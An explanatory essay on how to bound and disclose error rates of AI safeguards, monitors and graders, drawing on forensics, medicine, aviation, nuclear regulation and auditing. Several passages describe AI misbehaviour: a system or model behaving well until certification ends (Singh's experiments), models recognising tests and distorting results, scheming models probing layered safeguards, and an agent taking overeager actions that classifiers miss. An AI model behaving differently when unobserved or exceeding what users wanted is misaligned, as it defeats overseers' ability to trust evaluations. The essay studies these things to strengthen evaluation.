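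*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections for studies that look for harm by measuring how much an AI system improves people's ability to do something dangerous. A strict correction makes a real effect easier to miss in those studies, whereas in a test for absence it makes a false all-clear less likely. The paper also advises against reporting "no significant difference" as evidence of safety, since a small enough study will rarely find one. It recommends an equivalence test instead, in which the developer states beforehand the smallest effect that would matter and then has to show that the true effect is smaller.

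### Failures that the grader misses

All these calculations assume that the grader detects every failure. If it misses some, the recorded failure rate is the true rate multiplied by the grader's recall, so the developer has to divide the bound on recorded failures by the recall to get a bound on real ones. After 520 trials with no recorded failures and a recall of 80%, the bound is 0.57% / 0.8, or about 0.72%.

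If the grader's recall is unknown, a test with no recorded failures puts no upper bound on the model's failure rate. A grader that passed everything would record no failures even for a model that failed every time.

The developer only has an estimate of the recall. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 66%. To stay 95% confident in the final figure, the developer can use a 97.5% bound for each part, which gives at most 0.71% for recorded failures and at least 66% for recall. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.1%, nearly double the original bound. This calculation assumes that the 50 known failures resemble the ones the tested model would produce. A grader that easily spots explicit instructions for a weapon may miss the same instructions written in code.

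When the grader does record some failures, some of them may be false alarms. Rogan and Gladen published a correction for both errors in 1978, in a paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

true rate = (recorded rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The recorded rate is the share of all outputs that the grader marked as failures. It includes both real failures the grader caught and acceptable outputs it wrongly marked. Adding these two sources and solving for the true rate gives the formula, which medical papers usually write with sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate).

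For example, if a grader with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate marks 30 of 1,000 outputs as failures, the corrected failure rate is (3% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or about 2.5%. This is consistent with the 30 marks, because the grader would correctly mark about 20 of 25 real failures and wrongly mark about 10 of the 975 acceptable outputs.

The correction is sensitive to its inputs when failures are rare. If the false-positive rate were 2%, the corrected rate would fall by about half, to 1.3%. If the grader's recall equals its false-positive rate, the grader can't distinguish failures from acceptable outputs, and the formula divides by zero. If the grader records no failures, the formula gives a negative number, so the developer should instead divide the upper bound by recall.

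### When the failure rate changes after the test

Even a perfect grader measures only the failure rate during the test. Unlike a faulty part, an attacker can wait until testing is over. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, analyses an attacker who waits until a robot or AI agent has its safety certificate and then interferes with it, for instance by altering the information it receives. Singh compares this to the illegal software in some cars that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them.

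During the assessment, the evaluator sees exactly what an untouched system would produce, so no analysis of the results can reveal the attacker. If the certificate is permanent and nobody inspects the system afterwards, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least:

uses after certification × (event rate under attack − normal event rate) × chance that a normal system is certified

If a system has a 95% chance of certification and is then used 40 times with an event rate of 90% instead of 22.5%, the expected number of extra events is about 26. A stricter test doesn't help if it still certifies normal systems just as often. In one of Singh's robot tasks, ruling out a rise of one percentage point in the event rate would take about 23,000 trials, and the attacker could still wait for them to finish. The test's statistical guarantee would still hold, because it covers only behaviour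 during the assessment.

Singh tried the strategy in simulation. In a task with several robots, the system commanded them to move too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the attack added about two security violations for every four tasks. In both experiments the attacker knew when certification had happened, which a real attacker might not know. Singh therefore gave a language model a harmful goal and only unreliable hints about whether the assessment was over. On average, the model put the probability that certification had passed at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, the figures were 14% and 49%.

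The defence is to keep monitoring a certified system and be able to withdraw its certificate. In one experiment, continued monitoring cut violations from 12 to about 4 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and current score. Part of this reduction came from withdrawing certificates, which also stops systems from doing useful work.

In an AI safety case, an upper bound on the failure rate from pre-release tests is most informative about failures that nobody is trying to cause. Claims about attackers, or about a model that might wait until deployment to misbehave, also need evidence about what happens after release.

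### Why testing cannot establish extremely low rates

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before modern AI. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a common requirement for passenger aircraft, that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion hours of operation. This requirement isn't excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years of flying, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

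By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce that to 342 years. The AI safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues sets a target of a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million, which by the same rule would take 30 million years without a disaster to demonstrate.

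Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, because each fix tends to help less than the one before. Littlewood and Strigini give records from the testing of a command-and-control system:

| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

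The system became more reliable, but each improvement took proportionally more testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

A fix can also introduce a new fault, so test results from before the fix don't fully apply to the repaired program. I think this is an even bigger problem for AI developers, who often retrain a model after finding a failure. Retraining can change the model's behaviour on any prompt, so a developer who adds the old model's failure-free trials to the new model's is assuming that the behaviour stayed the same.

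Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited the argument and found that it still held. They explained that the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect, and rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed number. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but as the number of trials grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the "test oracle" (the engineers' term for a grader) is completely trustworthy. If the grader might miss the failure in question, even a billion trials with no recorded failures are little evidence that it won't occur.

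### What earlier evidence can add

A developer usually knows something about a system before testing it. Bayesian statistics represents this knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, which the test results update. In a simple version, the rule of three becomes 3/(n + b), where b is one more than the number of clean trials the earlier evidence counts for. Browne attributes this formula to Jovanovic and Levy.

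Suppose a developer has 520 clean trials of a new model and 2,000 of its predecessor, and counts each older trial as a quarter of a new one. The upper bound on the failure rate falls from 0.57% to about 0.29%. Nearly half of the evidence now depends on the judgement that the two models are similar, which the developer has to defend. For a target of one in a billion, the earlier evidence would have to count as almost 3 billion clean trials, and the new tests would add very little. Littlewood and Strigini likewise found that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims but still falls far short of the most demanding requirements.

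Ignoring earlier evidence can also lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that deliberately cautious figures can backfire when used in later calculations. For example, a developer might have to choose between an old filter that missed 20 of 1,000 attacks and a new one that missed none of 100. Comparing the old filter's 2% miss rate with the new filter's 3% upper bound favours the old one. But if every miss rate was equally plausible before testing, the new filter's expected miss rate is about 1%, so the developer would probably be choosing the worse filter.

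*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding several bounds together also makes the estimate too cautious. Suppose harm could happen by ten routes, and each gets 300 clean trials, which puts the 95% bound for each route at about 1%. The ten bounds add up to 10%, but if the total risk were really 10%, at least one of the 3,000 trials would almost certainly have failed. The correct 95% bound on the total is about 1%, the same as for a single route.

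A safety case that relies on a prior should give the bound both with and without it, so that a reviewer who rejects the prior still has a usable number.

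## How other fields report error rates they have not measured

Calculating an upper confidence bound on an error rate requires trials. Forensic scientists, doctors, engineers and auditors have all had to decide what an expert may claim when nobody has run any trials, or when no feasible number of trials would be enough. Their answers differ a lot, partly because some of these fields could have measured their error rates and neglected to, while others can't measure them.

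### Forensic science

For much of the twentieth century, American fingerprint examiners testified that their method could not be wrong. The Justice Department called it "infallible" in a 1984 publication. Examiners blamed any mistake on the person who made it, and so treated the error rate of the method itself as zero. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified to one error in 11 million cases, because the FBI had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of only one mistake. That count is an extreme case of verification bias because it leaves out every mistake that nobody noticed.

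The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) collected these examples in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). PCAST proposed that a method that depends on an examiner's judgement has "foundational validity" only if several independent groups have given examiners samples with known answers and measured how often the examiners were wrong. Without such tests, PCAST wrote, an examiner's statement that two samples look alike is "scientifically meaningless". Training, certification and long experience can't replace these tests, because examiners rarely find out whether their answers in real cases were right.

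PCAST also wanted jurors to hear the upper confidence bound, since the dangerous mistake for a defendant is to understate the false-positive rate. A false positive here is a declared match between samples from different sources. The main studies gave these figures:

| Study | False positives | Best estimate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
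| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade police | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Firearms, Ames Laboratory | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

PCAST accepted fingerprint analysis as valid based on the first two studies. It did not accept firearms analysis, in which examiners match bullets and cartridge cases to a gun, because only one well-designed study existed. That study found a lower error rate than the Miami-Dade study, but nobody had reproduced the result.

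The two fingerprint estimates differ by a factor of 25, and PCAST wanted jurors to hear both. In the Miami-Dade study, 35 of the 42 errors appeared to be clerical, and removing them would have lowered the upper bound on the error rate to 1 in 73. But clerical errors can also lead to wrongful convictions, and PCAST objected to removing them because researchers should not decide what to exclude after seeing the results.

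### What prosecutors and examiners objected to

The National District Attorneys Association (2016) rejected the report in a letter to President Obama. It complained that PCAST demanded independent studies while PCAST's co-chair sat on the board of the Innocence Project, which campaigns against wrongful convictions. It also complained that the working group included no forensic scientists, and argued that comparing marks on bullets is "technical" or "specialized" knowledge, for which the Supreme Court does not require scientific validity. The Justice Department also rejected the report in January 2021. According to a summary by Forensic Resources, a website for defence lawyers, the department argued that examiners compare features by eye and don't measure anything, so the standards of measurement science don't apply.

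These arguments mostly concern who may judge the evidence and whether a court may admit it. They have little bearing on how often examiners are wrong, which a juror needs to know whatever the method's legal classification.

The prosecutors' more substantial objection was that PCAST had used an arbitrary standard to dismiss a list of more than 40 peer-reviewed studies, involving close to a thousand examiners, that firearms examiners had given it. PCAST dismissed the studies mainly because many of them used a "closed set", in which the gun that fired each bullet was always among the options. An examiner could then get every answer right by picking the closest match. In studies of this kind, examiners made 2 false positives in 10,230 answers. In another study, the guns for two of the samples were not among the options, and examiners made 4 false positives in 192 conclusive answers on those samples,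 or 1 in 48. An AI monitor would get similar help from a test in which every batch of transcripts contained exactly one attack.

PCAST then invited its critics to send any well-designed studies it had missed. Its 2017 addendum reports that 26 parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. The Justice Department had complained of "numerous" omissions but told PCAST that it had no further studies to suggest. A committee that covers hair comparison acknowledged that the method's error rate "is not currently known" but denied that this made the discipline any less scientific, which PCAST saw as the central problem.

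FBI scientists used DNA to recheck 80 pairs of hairs that examiners had found indistinguishable, and 9 pairs (11%) came from different people. PCAST calls this an error rate, but it is one minus the precision, which depends on how many of the suspects were guilty, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate.

PCAST's rule has had a gradual effect. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a review of more than a century of American cases, found that judges increasingly express scepticism and limit what firearms examiners may say. A December 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert testimony targets unreliable methods and overstated conclusions, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments*. In *State v. Adams* (2025), the defendant argued that the state had not shown the standard firearms method to be scientifically valid, and the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed the trial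 court's decision. The Justice Department rejected PCAST's report but forbids its own examiners to claim a zero error rate or absolute certainty. The two sides now largely agree that nobody should claim perfection, but they still disagree about whether an examiner without a measured error rate should testify at all.

### Inconclusive answers

Firearms examiners may also answer "inconclusive", and the error rate depends heavily on how researchers count these answers. In the Ames study, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of samples from different guns. They correctly ruled out a match in 1,421, wrongly declared one in 22 and called 735 inconclusive. This gives three possible rates:

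- 22 of the 1,443 conclusive answers, or 1.5%
- 22 of all 2,178 comparisons, or 1.0%
- 757 of 2,178, or 35%, if an inconclusive answer counts as an error

PCAST preferred to calculate error rates from conclusive answers only, because prosecutors mostly use conclusive answers. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers, 10 false positives and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. The method's error rate would be 1% over all tests but 100% over conclusive answers.

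Defenders of firearms forensics, writing in Scientific American, point out that inconclusive answers do not send people to jail. Faigman, who was an adviser to PCAST, and his colleagues reply in *The Field of Firearms Forensics is Flawed* (2022) that examiners can use such answers to avoid being marked wrong. A second Ames study found a false-positive rate below 1%, but the overall error rate was 52% if inconclusive answers counted as errors. Examiners who saw the same bullets again gave the same answer only two-thirds of the time. The 52% is a poor estimate of how often an examiner would incriminate the wrong person, but the figure below 1% is also hard to trust if examiners answer differently in real cases.

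Managers at Houston's crime laboratory slip test samples into ordinary casework, and examiners sometimes recognise them. Undark (2026) reports that when this happened, the examiners appeared to call a higher share of cases inconclusive. An AI model that suspects a test and refuses to answer would distort its measured error rate in much the same way. Houston's approach is worth copying. A developer can slip known attacks into the live traffic that a monitor reads, and should then report how often the monitor, or the model it watches, appeared to recognise them as tests.

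Two other features of forensic studies apply less well to AI. Examiners' skills change slowly, so a ten-year-old study still describes the profession reasonably well, whereas a developer may replace a model within months. Examiners also differ from one another, whereas copies of an AI model have the same weaknesses. The Justice Department suggested to PCAST that when a second examiner checks the first, one can multiply their error rates, which would turn 1 in 24 into 1 in 576. PCAST replied that a difficult print may mislead both examiners, so their errors may be correlated. This problem is worse when one copy of an AI model checks another, because of their shared weaknesses.

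AI developers also have less excuse for leaving an error rate unmeasured, because they can run a filter on thousands of labelled cases in an afternoon. Each examiner in the Ames study made 15 comparisons by hand.

### Diagnostic medicine

Some forensic scientists compared their work to medicine, where doctors often rely on experience. PCAST answered that doctors act with the patient's consent and for the patient's benefit. But medical researchers have a detailed convention for reporting the accuracy of diagnostic tests, which they developed after many tests turned out to be less accurate than first claimed.

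A well-known example is a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that some tumours release. In 1969, researchers reported that the test was positive in 35 of 36 patients with colorectal cancer. Those patients had advanced disease, and nobody had measured how often the test missed early cancers, which a screening programme would need to find. The test did much worse in later studies of people with early cancers.

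STARD 2015 is a 30-item checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and many medical journals ask authors to follow it. It is built around a comparison between the test under study (the "index test") and the best available way to establish the truth (the "reference standard"), such as a biopsy. Authors have to:

- describe how they recruited patients and how severe the disease was
- draw a flow diagram of how many patients received each test, so that readers can see who never had the reference test
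- explain how they handled missing and indeterminate results
- give a table of index results against reference results
- report each accuracy estimate with its precision, such as a 95% confidence interval
- say whether the people reading one test knew the result of the other.

The rule on indeterminate results would largely settle the argument in forensics about what to count. Suppose 200 patients have a disease, and the test being evaluated is positive for 150, negative for 30 and unreadable for 20. Leaving out the unreadable results gives a recall of 150 in 180, or 83%. Counting them all as misses gives 75%, and counting them all as detections gives 85%. If a paper reports all three counts, readers can calculate whichever figure they need.

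STARD has improved reporting, though less than its designers hoped. Korevaar and colleagues checked 112 studies published in 2012 against the original 2003 checklist and found that they reported an average of 15.3 of its 25 items, up from 11.9 in studies from 2000. A weak study can also comply fully with the checklist. For example, if nobody gave the reference test to patients whose index test was negative, the author can comply by disclosing this. Readers can then tell that the false-negative rate is unknown.

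Most of the checklist would suit a study of an AI filter, and the flow diagram would show how many test cases the grader never scored. The checklist is much harder to apply to a test for hidden objectives, because there is no equivalent of a biopsy to settle whether a model has one. Diagnostic studies also rely on the disease being the same in the study as in the clinic, but a model might behave better because it is being tested. Each new version of a model or monitor also needs a new study, whereas a hospital may use the same blood test for years.

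### Aviation software

Doctors can usually measure a test's error rate if they enrol enough patients. Aircraft engineers can't do this for their most critical software because, as Littlewood and Strigini showed, no feasible amount of testing could demonstrate the required failure rate of one in a billion hours.

Aircraft engineers estimate the risk from parts such as pumps and circuits by combining failure rates from testing and past use. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, they instead assign each piece of software a level based on the worst thing it could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how rigorously they must develop and check the software, with 71 objectives for Level A and 26 for Level D.

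One Level A objective is to show through tests that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If the software allows reverse thrust only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, this takes at least three cases: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Engineers must also trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement, so that all the code in the program has a purpose.

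DO-178C assigns no failure probability to any level and warns against treating a level as a failure rate. An engineer can therefore say that the software met the Level A objectives, but not that it fails less than once in a billion hours. The regulator accepts meeting the objectives as a reason to let the aircraft fly, without inferring a failure rate from it.

Airliners have a very good safety record under this approach, although nobody can tell how much of it is due to the standard and how much to pilots, backup systems and decades of learning from accidents. One known weakness is that software can correctly implement a bad requirement. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, software that was working as specified repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor.

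An AI safety case could use DO-178C for the ordinary software around a model, such as the permission check that stops an agent from deleting files. The standard doesn't suit the model itself. Nobody writes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) to satisfy particular requirements, so developers can't trace the weights to requirements. Test coverage also means little, because a few prompts may execute nearly every line of the program that runs the model while revealing very little about its behaviour. Aviation engineers can work out which parts of a program a change affects and recheck only those, but AI developers can't do this after retraining a model.

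An AI developer who writes "we followed a rigorous process" makes the same kind of argument as an aviation engineer, but without the decades of flights that make the engineer's argument believable.

### Nuclear reliability limits

UK nuclear engineers give software a numerical failure rate, but the regulator limits how low a rate they can claim. They count failures per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which a safety system has to act, such as shutting down the reactor. For a single software-based system, the Office for Nuclear Regulation will not normally accept a claim of fewer than about one failure in 10,000 demands, even if the software has never failed.

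Under the regulator's safety assessment principles, operators may not claim a probability lower than one in 100,000 for failures that disable all the duplicate parts of a system at once. The limit is a judgement about what anyone could support with evidence. It applies to simple systems, and for complex or novel ones the limit may be only one in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Operators also need to support the number they claim with evidence of excellent development, as in aviation, and independent checks on the finished product, which can include statistical testing. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of one in 10,000 with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure, which is feasible.

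The limit affects how engineers design the plant. Suppose a fault requires a shutdown once every ten years, and the operator wants a failed shutdown to be less likely than one in ten million per year:

1. With the software at its limit, a failed shutdown would happen about once in 100,000 years.
2. The target is once in ten million years, which is 100 times rarer.
3. The plant therefore needs a second shutdown system that works in at least 99 of every 100 cases where the software fails.

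This second system has to be different enough that the same flaw won't disable both. Sizewell B, which began operating in 1995, has a software-based protection system and a second one that uses no software. The designers of the reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C also added a non-computerised backup because regulators had concerns about the design.

The rule is good at preventing exaggerated claims because an operator gains nothing by arguing that the software is better than the limit. It is harder to tell whether the limit is correct, since reactors rarely need emergency shutdowns and operating experience accumulates slowly. A system could also be much worse than its limit, so operators still need evidence that it meets the limit.

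An AI developer could adopt the idea but not the number. The nuclear figure is for fairly small programs that read a fixed set of sensors and seldom change. Anthropic's improved classifiers missed about one in 20 generated attacks in its 2025 tests, a rate about 500 times the nuclear limit. The argument for a second system also assumes that reactor faults aren't chosen to exploit the first system's weaknesses. An attacker would look for those weaknesses, and a scheming model might too, so a developer can't simply multiply the two systems' failure rates.

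### Auditing

Auditors have the most developed vocabulary for distinguishing between finding a problem and being unable to find out whether there is one. Many companies that store other people's data hire an accounting firm to produce a SOC 2 report on their controls, such as access approvals and backups. In a Type I report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the tests and results.

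These reports replaced an older kind that companies had often misused. Some companies advertised themselves as "SAS 70 certified", even though SAS 70, an auditing standard, offered no certification and set no minimum level of security. Customers took an auditor's visit as proof that the controls worked.

For the file-tidying agent described earlier, a Type I auditor would check that the system requires approval for every deletion. A Type II auditor might pick 25 deletions from the past year and look for a recorded approval of each. If all 25 have one, the rate of unapproved deletions could still be as high as 1 in 9 by the calculation PCAST uses. Even approval of every deletion wouldn't show that the approval step catches wrong deletions. A Type II report therefore provides more than design evidence but often less than efficacy evidence.

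If a company had no security incidents during the period an audit covers, the auditor can't test how its staff respond to them and should report that the incident response control did not operate. An AI developer that has never needed its emergency shutdown procedure could use the same wording.

A scope limitation arises when an auditor can't get enough evidence, perhaps because the company has lost four months of logs. What the auditor does next depends on how much of the overall conclusion is in doubt:

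| | Limited effect on the conclusion | Pervasive effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a serious problem | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor couldn't get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

Auditors give a qualified opinion when they endorse a company's accounts except for a stated item, and an adverse opinion when they find that the accounts are wrong. In a disclaimer, they decline to give any opinion and explain why. The US Securities and Exchange Commission won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has issued a disclaimer. An AI developer that wrote "we express no opinion on the monitor's miss rate" would be using the right form, but in most places nothing would stop it from releasing the system.

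The system also has weaknesses, because the company chooses and pays the auditor and decides which services the report covers. But auditors have one advantage over AI evaluators. They sample records of ordinary work after the fact, so staff can't know at the time which transactions an auditor will pick. Sampling a model's deployment logs would reduce the problem of models recognising tests in the same way, although the sample would contain only situations that had already arisen. If the developer had replaced the model halfway through the year, the auditor would have to report on the two versions separately.

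### Certificates for products that change

Security evaluators have already encountered this problem with ordinary products. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying products such as routers and operating systems, a laboratory tests one version of a product in one configuration. If the manufacturer later fixes a security flaw, the owner can either install the fix and run an uncertified version or keep the certified version with a known flaw, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a review of how these evaluations fail. Certificates can be extended to cover minor updates, but more slowly than the updates are released.

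Patel, who used to carry out such evaluations, also explains why evidence that a safeguard worked is harder to record than evidence of an ordinary success. If a tester enters a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows only that the connection closed, not why. An AI filter that blocks a harmful request might likewise have done so because of an unusual character or a software fault. A tester can check for this by sending a harmless request with the same features.

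Testing also tends to be least thorough where it is hardest, and Patel points out that buyers can't see this from the certificate. These observations are based on one person's experience at one laboratory, supplemented by public documents, and Patel makes no claim about how common each failure is.

One of Patel's remedies is a command that lets an administrator check whether a device is still in the configuration the laboratory tested. AI developers could offer something similar by publishing the model version, system prompt and filter thresholds behind each reported error rate, along with a way to compare them with the live system. If the two didn't match, users would know that the published rate may no longer apply, and the developer would have to rerun the test to find the new one.

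## How to disclose an error rate that was never measured

Developers often publish a safety case before they have measured every error rate it depends on. The US standards agency NIST allows for this in its voluntary guidance on AI risk, which it is now revising. Under the guidance's *Measure* function, NIST asks organisations to document properly any risks that they will not or cannot measure. Many don't, though usually not out of dishonesty. *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper about false positives in science, attributes missing measurements mostly to convention and to reporting formats that don't call for them.

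### Ways of hiding a missing rate

When a developer hasn't measured how often a monitor misses, the simplest option is to describe the monitor in detail and leave that figure out. Readers notice the omission only if they already know to look for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies' published safety policies. It gave an Anthropic policy, since replaced, 10% for evidence that its safeguards against misaligned models were good enough. The policy hadn't defined how good they needed to be, so there was no standard for the evidence to meet.

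A developer can also report a zero from a check that never ran. For example, the statement "The monitor raised no alerts" is true even if somebody forgot to switch the monitor on.

A safety case can mistakenly report a design target as a result. For example, a specification might require a filter to catch 99% of attacks, and a later draft of the safety case might state that the filter catches 99%. Jeon (2026), in *Silent Success*, a collection of nine software failures, describes a similar gap in LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects applications to language models. Users could set how long the program kept stored answers. The program read and saved this setting but never applied it when writing to one of its stores, where answers still expired after 60 seconds. It gave no error message, and anyone who reported the chosen time as the actual one would have been wrong.

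A borrowed rate comes from another model or setting. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" that uses classifiers instead of a person to approve or block its actions. According to a summary by the blog gu-log (2026), Anthropic found that the system missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, which went beyond what the user wanted. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test in which the system missed 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81%). The testers wrote 128 scenarios based on four routine jobs, such as restarting a service, and had another Claude model label the actions, with some human checking.

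Both figures may be right for the cases they were measured on. But a company that uses the agent to maintain servers can't put "misses 17% of overeager actions" in its safety case as if it had measured that rate, because the miss rate on its servers could be several times higher.

Auto mode also shows how reporting only one error rate can mislead readers. According to gu-log, the first stage of the system wrongly blocked 8.5% of actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. The full system wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, but it missed 17% of the overeager ones. A developer who published only the false-positive rates would be telling the truth, but would make this trade-off look like a pure improvement.

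### A gate that passed without checking

Jeon's main example is a release gate, a program that determines whether a new version of some software can be released. The software searched stored sensor readings for certain conditions. Two of the gate's test cases checked for false positives by confirming that the software reported nothing when those conditions were absent.

In one run, the gate reported a pass after 48 seconds even though neither of the two false-positive checks had run and only six of the eight consistency checks had. Some cases had stopped with errors because a database they needed wasn't ready.

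The gate had followed its rules exactly. To check for false positives, it:

1. collected the cases that had produced a result
2. counted the violations among them
3. passed the software if the count was zero.

There were no results to collect, so the count was zero. The consistency rule blocked a release only if the gate found an inconsistency, so the two missing checks did not block any releases. The gate kept passing releases for about two weeks. The only outward sign was the short running time, which looked like good performance.

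Jeon's remedy adds a third result to "pass" and "violate", called "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a violation does. The repaired gate calculates the expected number of cases from the test definitions and prints it next to the number that ran. On its next run, it rejected the software for the same six-out-of-eight result it had been passing. Jeon also recommends trying every such gate on an input where nothing runs, because testers who use only working cases will never see this fault.

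A count of zero in a safety case needs similar care. Jeon distinguishes a check that ran and found nothing, a check that no input could trigger, and a check that never ran. Jeon at first missed this distinction in a system that put data through four checks in order. The last three had recorded no refusals, which Jeon took as information about those checks, but the first check had stopped every bad record before it reached them. The same can happen with layered safeguards. If one filter blocks every test attack, the filter behind it will have a perfect record even though no attack reached it.

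The repair only ensures that the checks run. It doesn't test whether the software detects what it should, and Jeon later found one detector that was within 0.000177 percentage points of no longer responding. Readers also can't fully verify the case, because Jeon removed everything that could identify the system. Jeon was looking for failures of this kind, so the nine cases don't indicate how common such failures are.

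### Assuming the chance rate

Some safety cases assume an error rate instead of measuring it. Kamitani and Shirakawa study what happens when researchers assume how often a convincing result would appear by luck. Someone who imagines a huge range of possible outputs concludes that a convincing one is very unlikely to be an accident. But an AI system may often produce convincing outputs, whether or not it has found anything. Kamitani and Shirakawa call the resulting overestimate of the evidence "phantom evidence".

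Their illustrative figures show how large it can be. Suppose a genuine finding looks convincing 90% of the time:

- If the observer assumes that luck would produce a convincing result once in a million tries, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.000001, or 900,000.
- If the system actually produces one in 50 tries when there is nothing to find, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.02, or 45.
- If the researcher also runs 20 analyses and reports the best, the chance of at least one convincing result is 1 − 0.98^20, or 33%, and the ratio is only 2.7.

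They acknowledge that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. They advise measuring the chance rate with a negative control, a test in which the thing to be found is absent and everything else stays the same.

For example, a developer might test a monitor on batches of 100 transcripts, with sabotage in one transcript per batch. If the monitor picks the right transcript 90% of the time and the developer assumes it would do so 1% of the time by chance, the likelihood ratio is 90. As a negative control, the developer could remove the sabotage from each batch and count how often the monitor still picks the transcript that used to contain it. If it does so 30% of the time, perhaps because the testers always put the sabotage in the longest transcript, the ratio is only 3.

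The control has to include the whole procedure. If the developer tried 20 prompts for the monitor and kept the best one, the control should repeat that search, or it will understate the chance rate. Kamitani and Shirakawa also want researchers to state what was absent from the control and what kind of data they used, because either can change the chance rate.

### Five statuses

Other researchers have proposed ways to record what an evaluation did and didn't establish. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives each claim about an AI system one of four statuses: supported within stated limits, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. It requires any remaining risk to be reported as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never silently zero". *Beyond accuracy* (2026), on AI in public services, suggests a short record of the intended use, the tested version and configuration, the population and the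 exclusions. Medicine and auditing have similar conventions.

The scheme below is a synthesis of these practices, applied to individual error rates. Nobody has tested it in this form, and the proposals by Srivastava and in *Beyond accuracy* are also untested. Every rate that the safety case depends on gets one status:

| Status | When it applies | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The developer counted errors on suitable cases | All seven details listed below |
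| Bounded | The data limit the rate but don't give a useful estimate, often because the test found no errors | All seven details, and how the developer calculated the bound |
| Estimated by judgement | People gave a figure without a test | Who they were, what they knew, their range, and whether they answered separately |
| Borrowed | The figure comes from another model, version or setting | The source, its seven details, and the known differences |
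| Not measured | The developer has no figure of any of these kinds | The reason, the claims that depend on the rate, and the test that would measure it |

The seven details are:

- the event, meaning exactly what counts as an error
- the population, meaning what kind of cases the developer used and where they came from
- the denominator, including any cases that dropped out
- the interval
- the grader, with its own error rates if anyone has measured them
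- the system version, including prompts and thresholds
- the date.

Even an unmeasured rate needs an event, a population, a version and a date, because otherwise nobody can tell what is missing.

The method used to calculate an upper bound matters because different methods give different results. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) reports no false positives in 10,000 harmless samples and uses the Wilson interval to give an upper bound of 0.0384%. The rule of three would give 0.03%. The population sampled matters more here, because the samples came from templates and the paper warns that this test can't show how the system handles content it wasn't tuned for.

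A status describes how the developer knows the rate, not whether the rate is acceptable. A measured miss rate of 15% might support the claim that a filter catches most attacks but refute the claim that it catches 95% of them. Srivastava requires developers to set the acceptable rate before the test, so they can't adjust it to fit the result.

An error rate's status can also change without a new test. Srivastava proposes that developers list the components each piece of evidence depends on, such as the model or the prompt. A major change to a critical component would then invalidate the evidence, while a small change to a peripheral one would have no effect. In the five-status scheme, a measured rate becomes a borrowed one when the developer changes the system in a way that could affect the rate.

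Developers should list the rates from the safety case before looking at the results. Jeon's repaired gate uses the same precaution, comparing the checks that ran with the checks that should have run. The list will normally include both error rates for each safeguard and each grader. Readers should treat any rate missing from the table as not measured.

### An example

A hypothetical company runs a coding agent with four safeguards. A filter blocks destructive commands, a scanner stops the agent from publishing passwords, engineers approve changes to live software, and a monitor model checks the agent's transcripts for deliberate sabotage. Each safeguard has two error rates, so the table needs eight rows.

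| Error | Status | Rate, with 95% interval or bound | Cases and grader | Version and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses a destructive command | Measured | 30 of 200, or 15% (10% to 21%) | Written by outside testers, labelled by two engineers | Agent 4.2, August 2026 |
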